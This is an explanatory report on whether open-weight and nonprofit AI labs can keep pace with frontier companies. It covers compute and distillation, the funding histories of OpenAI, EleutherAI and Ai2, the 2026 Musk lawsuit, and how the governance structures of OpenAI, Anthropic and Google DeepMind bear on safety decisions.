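One way to narrow the gap is to design models that need less compute. Many open-weight developers use a mixture of experts, a design that divides the model into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time. DeepSeek has published several of its own methods for saving compute, including a compressed memory of earlier text and a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another instead of using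 a second model to judge them. But inventing such methods takes experiments that also need compute, and Epoch AI notes that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger training runs. Richer labs can also adopt any method that a poorer lab publishes.

Copying a model takes fewer resources than inventing one. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But copying cannot give a lab the lead, and it takes time. Even a lab that knew exactly how a rival's new model worked would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the rival would keep making progress during that time.

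A lab can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is often loosely called distillation. This can save a lot of compute, because the stronger model's developer has already used the compute needed to discover how to solve the problems. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of these answers.

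Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and three Qwen models trained on its output. MATH and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, with AIME the harder, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
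| Qwen trained on R1's output | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's output | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen trained on R1's output | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost nearly two-thirds of it on AIME. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. A frontier lab can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to chosen customers. A model learns to reason across many kinds of task largely through its own trial and error, so the poorer lab still has to build practice tasks and pay for reinforcement learning.

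Labs can also save resources by keeping an old base model and improving only the post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as built on K3's base with substantially more computation for reinforcement learning. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro was 64.

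A nonprofit can also build on a company's base model. For Tülu 3, Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3 base and tried to beat Meta's own post-training, but the result cannot be fully open because Meta has not published Llama's training data. A nonprofit also lacks the millions of users who show a company where its model fails. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training their models directly on this feedback.

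Falling prices also help poorer labs. Mozilla reports that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, so a poor lab can now afford to generate far more training examples and run far more tests. But richer labs benefit from the same fall, and GPT-4's level of performance is now old. Prices can also rise again, as in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

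### Can efficiency make up for ten times less compute?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho concluded that a lab with a tenth of a richer lab's compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Ho argues that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more. If both labs halve the cost of training, the richer one still has ten times as much compute. New methods spread in both directions, and the richest labs can test more ideas and pay for the best researchers. Distillation is the main exception because it mostly helps labs that are behind. Ho tentatively estimates that it makes a poorer lab's compute go several times further, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap.

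Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates suggest that a poorer lab could nearly match a frontier model less than six months after its release, with about a tenth of the training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its model and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Epoch AI calls the figure for GPT-5 speculative, and neither total includes failed experiments.

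This is consistent with Ho's conclusion. By January 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7. Efficient methods let Moonshot follow at a distance but not overtake, and keeping that distance depends on the difference in compute staying about the same. Ho thinks the difference had not changed much by April 2026 but may well widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build larger data centres and export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Frontier labs can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their research.

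If a company with a tenth of the compute ends up half a year behind, a nonprofit with a hundredth or less will probably be much further behind. No one has directly measured the relationship between compute and lag, but Olmo's position is consistent with this expectation.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A single score can hide large differences between kinds of work, even among closed models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mozilla found a similar pattern when it compared Kimi K3 with closed models. Kimi led in building websites and came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. But in professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means that Claude would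 win about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

Long documents are another weakness. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Someone who needs to search a large archive would notice that difference far more than a few points on a general index. Most of the benchmark results Mozilla collected come from the models' developers.

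These estimates cover only publicly available models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI notes that closed labs don't always release their best. The true lag behind the most capable models in existence is therefore longer, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

A benchmark also doesn't measure whether a developer has enough chips to serve its users. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

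## Why have nonprofit labs converted, shrunk or changed course?

OpenAI, EleutherAI and Ai2 tried to build leading AI models without shareholders, and none of them now trains a frontier model as a nonprofit. OpenAI turned to investors in 2019 and is now a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. EleutherAI refused to convert and stopped building large models. Ai2 still publishes models, but in 2026 it lost its chief executive and the core of the team behind Olmo. The cost of compute was a large part of the reason in each case.

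### OpenAI's search for capital

OpenAI received about $137 million in gifts in its first four years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy attributes roughly a third of that to co-founder Elon Musk, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives his contribution as $38 million, which is about 28 percent.

Much of what outsiders know about the thinking of OpenAI's founders comes from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about emails he wrote before the 2015 launch, in which he considered whether a standard for-profit company would be better.

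The founders returned to the subject in 2017, after OpenAI's software beat a top player of the video game Dota 2. The win made the tiny nonprofit look like a serious competitor to Google, then the leader in AI research. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* reports Altman's testimony that Musk responded by saying they had to "figure out how to get way more capital". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also traced the discussion of a for-profit company to that win. Local News Matters reports that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, described "intense" talks that autumn about raising more money.

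OpenAI's founders fell out over control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes Altman dismissing the idea that anyone tried to "steal a charity". He testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's claim that Musk spoke of passing control to his children. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original mission and said he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 negotiations.

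Each man had good reason to make the other look greedy, so their accounts of motive deserve caution, but they agree much more closely about the funding problem. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk's own testimony also covered the founders' search for enough funding to compete with Google and other for-profit companies. By 2017, then, both sides of the later lawsuit doubted that gifts would be enough.

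Musk left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could buy a stake and earn a return up to a fixed limit, while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Microsoft invested that year. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures also bought in, and Fortune (2026) reports that this was its largest initial investment ever, by a factor of two. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The $122 billion was about 890 times as much as four years of gifts had brought in.

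Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. This was probably not yet true in 2019. The Chronicle puts the training cost of GPT-3, the 2020 model that led to ChatGPT, at $4.6 million, and OpenAI's gifts had averaged about $34 million a year. Even allowing for failed runs and experiments, a nonprofit could probably have built GPT-3. But by early 2025 OpenAI was spending more than $100 million to train a single model, about three years of gifts at the old rate, not counting the research behind it. Nobody tested whether donors or governments would have paid billions, but no AI nonprofit has raised money on that scale.

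OpenAI completed a second restructuring in October 2025, when the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns a little over a fifth of it.

The change also made some of the people who chose it very rich. Brockman testified that his stake was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial* reports that Musk's lawyers showed the court a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to ..." The entry gives a reason to discount the founders' claim that they had no alternative, since shares that attract investors can also enrich founders, but it does not show that OpenAI could have managed on gifts.

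### What the trial left undecided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a public purpose for something else. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted the damages to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

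On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. If the case had continued, the jurors and then the judge would have considered whether the founders misused Musk's gifts and broke commitments to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. They also said that Musk's gifts had no conditions attached, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

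Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the deadline for suing was a factual question and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Other donors have learned little from the case about their rights. Someone who gives money to an AI nonprofit today would be safer putting conditions in the grant agreement than relying on the lab's mission statement.

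### EleutherAI turns down $100 million

EleutherAI exists because of OpenAI's change of course. When OpenAI released GPT-3 without its source code, which the lab had not done before, members of a group on the chat service Discord decided to build an open equivalent. One of them, Stella Biderman, who now leads EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she did not want a model's developers "to control who can do what studies" of its biases and limits. The group became a nonprofit in early 2023.

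Two years later EleutherAI had given up building the largest open models "because there are other people doing it", as Biderman put it, with far higher budgets. Even the $6 million or so that DeepSeek claimed to have spent on training was double EleutherAI's annual budget. EleutherAI turned to policy work and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It also maintains widely used datasets and software for training models, which some government agencies rely on. Hundreds of volunteers do much of the research. Its grants come from two foundations, Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

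A venture capitalist offered EleutherAI $100 million on the condition that it drop its 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities. EleutherAI refused, but Biderman says she is used to foundations asking, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

Foundations have good reason to ask why nonprofit labs convert, because donors receive no shares in the company that they helped to build. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and received no stake, although Brockman received one without paying for it. Omidyar Network, one of EleutherAI's funders, helped to petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion.

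Venture capitalists won't invest in an AI nonprofit while it remains a charity, and foundations hesitate to fund it because it might later give up that status. EleutherAI can point to the offer it refused, but it can't guarantee what a future board would do. Biderman's account does not show how many grants EleutherAI has lost because of this suspicion, and its small budget may be due as much to how few foundations fund this kind of work.

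### Ai2 loses its leaders

Ai2 began with better prospects than EleutherAI because it had a rich patron in Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who started it in 2014. AI2 Incubator, a start-up backer whose leaders came from the institute, says in *Our Core Team* that Ai2 had more than $100 million a year from Allen's estate and other major donors. The incubator benefits from Ai2's reputation, so the figure may be too high, but even half of it would exceed what OpenAI received in an average year as a nonprofit. A lack of early money therefore can't explain why OpenAI reached the frontier and Ai2 did not. Unlike Ai2, OpenAI could sell stakes in itself when costs rose.

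In March 2026 Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive of Ai2 after two and a half years. He wanted to do research at the largest scale, and GeekWire asked the board's chair, Bill Hilf, why Farhadi couldn't do that at Ai2. Hilf answered that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". He thought that trying to keep pace with the technology companies might not be the best use of philanthropic money.

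Within weeks Farhadi had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* names three colleagues who went too: Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer; Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. By May the total had reached at least ten, including the core of the Olmo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. Ai2 described this as "a small number of departures". Ten people are about a twentieth of its staff, but they included the people who knew best how to train its main model. Nathan Lambert, who had organised much of the post-training, also left.

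Ai2's funding was changing at the same time. GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO* reports that before Farhadi's appointment in 2023, the institute and Allen's estate had been drawing up a ten-year plan under which the estate's funding would increase. The main donor is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that opened in August 2025 under Allen's instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual funding with funding for projects that Ai2 must propose. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models.

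The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. At least one of the fund's other grants is consistent with what the unnamed sources said. The Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* announces a fund-backed project to build open AI models for designing biological systems. The Allen Institute is a separate research centre from Ai2, so Ai2 has to compete with good biology research for the same donor's money.

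The fund could not have afforded to develop AI at the frontier. At the estimated $4 million an hour for OpenAI's research compute, its entire $3.1 billion would last about 32 days.

### What Ai2 does now

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, has been its interim chief executive since March 2026, a job he also did in 2022. Hilf said the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and acknowledged that few people have all three. A profile from about September by AI Engineer, a developer conference organizer, still listed Clark as interim head. By early December, Ai2 had not announced a permanent chief executive.

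Ai2 is still working on language models. In autumn 2026 it advertised for a *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo* to train its flagship open models, with a base salary of $174,240 to $261,360 plus bonuses. Even the top of that range is well below what a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to build only small ones. It also has a new computing cluster, which the OMAI grant paid for.

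But much of Ai2's recent work is applied. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published in May, Clark said its priorities were understanding how models behave, AI tools for scientists, robotics and the environment. Its releases since then include satellite data for mapping the planet and a model that writes scientific reports with citations. In November Google gave Ai2 a grant of about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to extend NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). Ai2 will add the ocean to the model so that it can project the climate 5 to 50 years ahead, and will release the training code.

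In one week spanning the end of November and the start of December 2026, Ai2 released several fully open projects, two of which show what a nonprofit can do with limited compute. Olmicro is a set of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share one design and training recipe, so researchers can see what changes with size alone. Ai2 does not expect anyone to choose Olmicro as an assistant. Kimi K3, the base of the leading open-weight model, has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro model.

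Ai2 also saved checkpoints throughout training and published them with the code, logs and test results. Researchers can use these checkpoints for experiments that are impossible with the final weights alone. For example, to find out when a model learns to do arithmetic, a researcher can test each checkpoint to see where the scores rise, then continue training from an earlier checkpoint with different data to see whether the ability still appears.

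The other project, DR Tulu 2, is a research agent with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching for documents, reading them and searching again. Developers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning on the live web. One attempt at a task often takes more than 100 searches, and a single training run can produce about 10 million, which is expensive because commercial search services charge for them. These services also limit how many searches a customer can make per second, so the training chips spend much of their time waiting.

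Ai2 avoided this by collecting the web pages in advance. Its software, DR-Anything, generates questions and marking criteria from a set of documents and a few names or facts, and answers the agent's searches from the local copy. In Ai2's experiments, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average wait for search results during an attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2 could therefore train the agent on longer tasks, with up to 150 tool uses per attempt, while some earlier open agents had trained with as few as 10.

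The agent did as well on the live web as in the simulation. Across ten benchmarks, it scored on average 9.7 points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open research agent, and more than 8 points higher than an agent built on a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model. These results show that a small team can lead in a narrow field by removing a cost that richer developers could afford to ignore, though the agent does not match the best closed ones.

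### How the pressures combine

When the cost of a leading model rises tenfold, a company can sell more shares to investors, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell and has to ask its donors for ten times as much. Donors get no financial return, so they compare the model with everything else the money could pay for. About $5 million from Google pays for a new generation of climate model, while the same amount would buy about an hour and a quarter of OpenAI's research compute. A foundation that cares about public benefit will usually choose the climate model, even if it thinks open language models are valuable.

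That choice affects the staff. Researchers who want to train the largest models can get the chips only at companies, which also pay more. Once they leave, the nonprofit has a weaker case for its next large grant. Events at Ai2 fit this pattern, although their order is uncertain. Hilf and Farhadi had been discussing his departure for about six months before the announcement, and outsiders can't tell how much the researchers left because of the change in funding and how much because of Microsoft's offer.

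Well-funded companies lose people too. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, August 2026) reported that a fourth co-founder had left the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. Google had just lost two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. The departures from Ai2 are therefore weaker evidence against the nonprofit form than they first appear. But Google can recover more easily than Ai2. It has many other senior researchers and can offer shares to attract replacements, while Ai2 lost much of one small team and must hire on a nonprofit's salaries.

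None of this forces a nonprofit to convert. EleutherAI and Ai2 did not, and Ai2 found another way to profit from equity by letting its researchers form companies. Apple bought one of these, Xnor.ai, in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, more than the OMAI grant. But the institute receives only part of the sale price, sales this large are rare, and Ai2 lost Farhadi to the company until he returned from Apple in 2023. Ai2 is also looking harder for outside money, and another of its job advertisements, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, describes a "reinvigorated partnerships function". Partners may keep the institute solvent, but they will also have views on what it should work on.

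### Should nonprofits compete at the frontier?

Biderman and Lambert both think a lab can succeed without building the most capable models. Biderman argues that the public needs experts who understand the technology and have no "vested financial interest in its commercial success". In the farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert makes a similar case for public scientists, arguing that open research trains the next generation and gives people the language they use to understand AI. Lambert thinks many researchers can do more good in open research than inside a frontier lab.

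There is good evidence that the work they defend is useful and can be done without a frontier model. EleutherAI published its Pythia models in 2023, and more than three years later Ai2 cited them as the precedent for Olmicro and said researchers had found them very useful. Outside groups have used Ai2's open models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning comes from.

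It is less clear whether the labs chose this work freely. EleutherAI has the better claim that it did, since it refused money that would have let it try something bigger. But Biderman said it gave up large models because others had more to spend. At Ai2, Hilf spoke mainly about cost, and people who wanted to build larger models left to do so. Ai2 seems to have worked well within a limit it did not choose.

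Lambert's post urges Ai2 to stay "as ambitious as possible" and to try to influence the cutting edge. Lambert nearly took an industry job and blames a system that makes it hard for scientists to get support for bold work in the public interest. Lambert plans to train medium-sized open models for particular tasks, where they could work alongside frontier models at a much lower cost. DR Tulu 2 is close to what Lambert has in mind.

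One argument for keeping nonprofits near the frontier is that some abilities can't be studied in small models. Olmicro is well suited to studying how abilities develop in pretraining, but it is much less useful for studying an agent that works for hours on a software project, because models of that size can't do the task. If only companies train models that can, outsiders have to take the companies' word for how those models do it. Clark complained in May that too much research on how models behave goes on "behind closed doors".

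Olmo trails the leading models, which contradicts his further claim that projects like it prove a lab can be open "and still operate at the frontier". A model behind the frontier can still be useful to researchers if it is recent enough to share the main features of the systems people use. Olmo 3 met that standard for reasoning models when it came out. Its compute cost perhaps $17 million, which a large foundation could pay every year. Ai2 will find it harder to keep the people who know how to train the next model.

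## Does a nonprofit or public-benefit structure change how a developer behaves?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to build AI for the benefit of humanity, but they have different legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and an independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. These arrangements determine who may stop a risky but profitable project. There is little public evidence that anyone has used such a power against a company's managers with lasting effect. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

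### Who can overrule whom

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Lévesque calls Google's parent company, Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's managers answer to Google's managers, who answer to Alphabet's board, which shareholders elect. This legal form gives no outside body the power to enforce DeepMind's mission.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only a minority of the shares in the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business, but it controls the corporation through its right to appoint and remove every director. If a new model could help criminals break into computers, an internal advisory group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security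 Committee can overrule that decision and, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI first proposed much weaker terms. Its December 2024 plan would have freed the company from the nonprofit's control and given the nonprofit shares to fund separate charitable projects (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because OpenAI was a charity, and they used that leverage to obtain the present terms. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the new company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring, still calls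 it a major loss for the public, but credits the nonprofit with keeping its responsibility for safety. The episode is good evidence that legal form can matter, since neither attorney general had comparable leverage over Google or Anthropic, which were never charities.

The foundation's independence is less certain than its powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation and the company had almost identical boards, and Transformer reported that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces one of Delaware's conditions, which gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, already met this requirement. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's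 board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Anthropic has no nonprofit above it. Its directors must weigh its public purpose and the people its conduct affects against shareholders' interests, but the law doesn't set how much each should count. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is therefore stricter on paper.

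Anthropic divides control among five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9 percent of the general shareholder vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the election of three directors |
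| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust has five seats, and its members cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $17 billion at the lowest price in Anthropic's November offer, but has pledged to give away 80 percent of that stake.

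Anthropic's trust cannot veto the release of a model. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a planned release was reckless, they could advise against it or replace directors, but the new directors would then have to overrule the managers. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that managers leave such decisions to the board.

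Even the trust's majority on the board has limits. One of its four seats was vacant when Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, so its appointees made up three of six directors. The trust must also seek approval to appoint one particular director of the four, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) that the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. If the trust lost that vote, it could be left in full control of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

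It is hard to say how else the trust might lose its power because the trust agreement is not public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes this and suggests that the agreement probably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. According to a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, overrides of this kind protect investors from severe losses but may weaken directors who pursue safety. The trustees' expertise matters too. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

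### What changes when a company lists its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing reduced investors' voting power. Previously, holders of preferred shares elected one of the seven directors and ordinary shareholders elected two. The founders' special share now decides all three seats. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

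The founders can lose this control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, their share follows the public's vote, and it disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no such limit. Founder control is also common among technology companies and is not in itself a safety measure. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

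Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares. If that lowers the share price, raising money for compute becomes more expensive and employees' stock pay loses value. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raises the prospect of "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if competitors pull ahead. Public benefit status gives directors some protection because they can defend a costly safety decision against a shareholder lawsuit, but it leaves them equally free to decide that the costs are too high.

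A stock market listing helps outsiders because it requires a company to disclose more about how it is governed. Aprill says it is hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed because the company has to publish so little. Much of what people know about the limits of Anthropic's trust comes from documents the company had to file before selling shares. OpenAI is preparing for its own listing, which would require similar disclosures.

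### The test of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the nonprofit's directors had full legal control of the company, and no investor could vote them out. Even so, Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Inside Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat.

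Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could offer jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to leave with him. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* treats this offer as proof that OpenAI had depended on Microsoft since its first investment in 2019. The directors could keep legal control, but they risked running a company with few staff and no willing investors.

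The nonprofit board's failure to remove its chief executive is weak evidence about whether such a board would stop a dangerous model. An independent review found that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. Staff might react differently if a board presented evidence that a specific model was unsafe. The board also explained its decision badly in public, and a better-prepared board might have kept more support.

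The episode also casts doubt on limiting shareholders' power, the usual way of protecting a company's mission. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable", because the people around a company can threaten its mission more than its shareholders do. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on some of the trust's decisions, so their influence no longer depends on threatening to resign. The vote could protect the company if the trust is reckless, but it could also protect the founders from a trust that is being cautious.

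Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, argued in an article that Time quotes that self-regulation will be unenforceable without external oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They had an obvious interest in blaming the system for their defeat, but OpenAI's later history gives their argument some support, since its nonprofit kept control of the company only after two attorneys general stepped in.

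### Do all three companies put money first?

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, published on the day Anthropic listed, compares the three companies to see whether their business structures affect what they do. Lévesque concludes that all three ultimately follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to their constant need for capital, which leaves them little reason to put humanity's benefit first when it would hurt their finances.

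This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from its other businesses. If Google behaves the same way, the need for outside capital can't be the whole reason. Competition is a likely alternative. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A nonprofit at the frontier could have that fear even without shareholders.

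Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards from its models for the Pentagon, which then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, while critics say its contract leaves broad room for military use. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their legal status cannot explain why their dealings with the Pentagon turned out differently.

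By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had reversed roles. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But by 1 September OpenAI was promising to release Astra broadly soon, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

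Anthropic also had no plan to release a stronger model, "Model 2", but this is weaker evidence of restraint. The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions never meant for the public, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. A company can therefore profit from a model without selling access to it.

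These companies have accepted some losses for safety, so Lévesque's conclusion is too strong as worded. But the losses were small enough to survive, and none involved giving up a place at the frontier. Accepting them may also have had commercial benefits. Withholding a tool for hackers can help a company avoid lawsuits and keep customers, and standing up to the Pentagon may make it easier to recruit researchers.

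OpenAI's charter commits the company to a major sacrifice. In the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence, it is supposed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values and help that project instead. Anthropic has been open about the limits of what it will do alone. Mowshowitz reads its filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but refusing to slow development unless the whole industry does. A company that puts profit first would do the same, and so would a sincere one that believed a less careful rival would replace it, so the companies' behaviour so far doesn't show which kind they are.

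The comparison can't show whether legal form changes behavior either, because it covers only three companies, which also differ in age, wealth, products and leadership, and there is no frontier nonprofit to compare them with. OpenAI allows a rough comparison over time because it changed its legal form twice. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement, along with a commitment to be "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors, and disbanded its mission alignment team. These changes fit what Lévesque would predict. But competition also became much fiercer over the same years, and a mission statement shows little about how a company tests its models.

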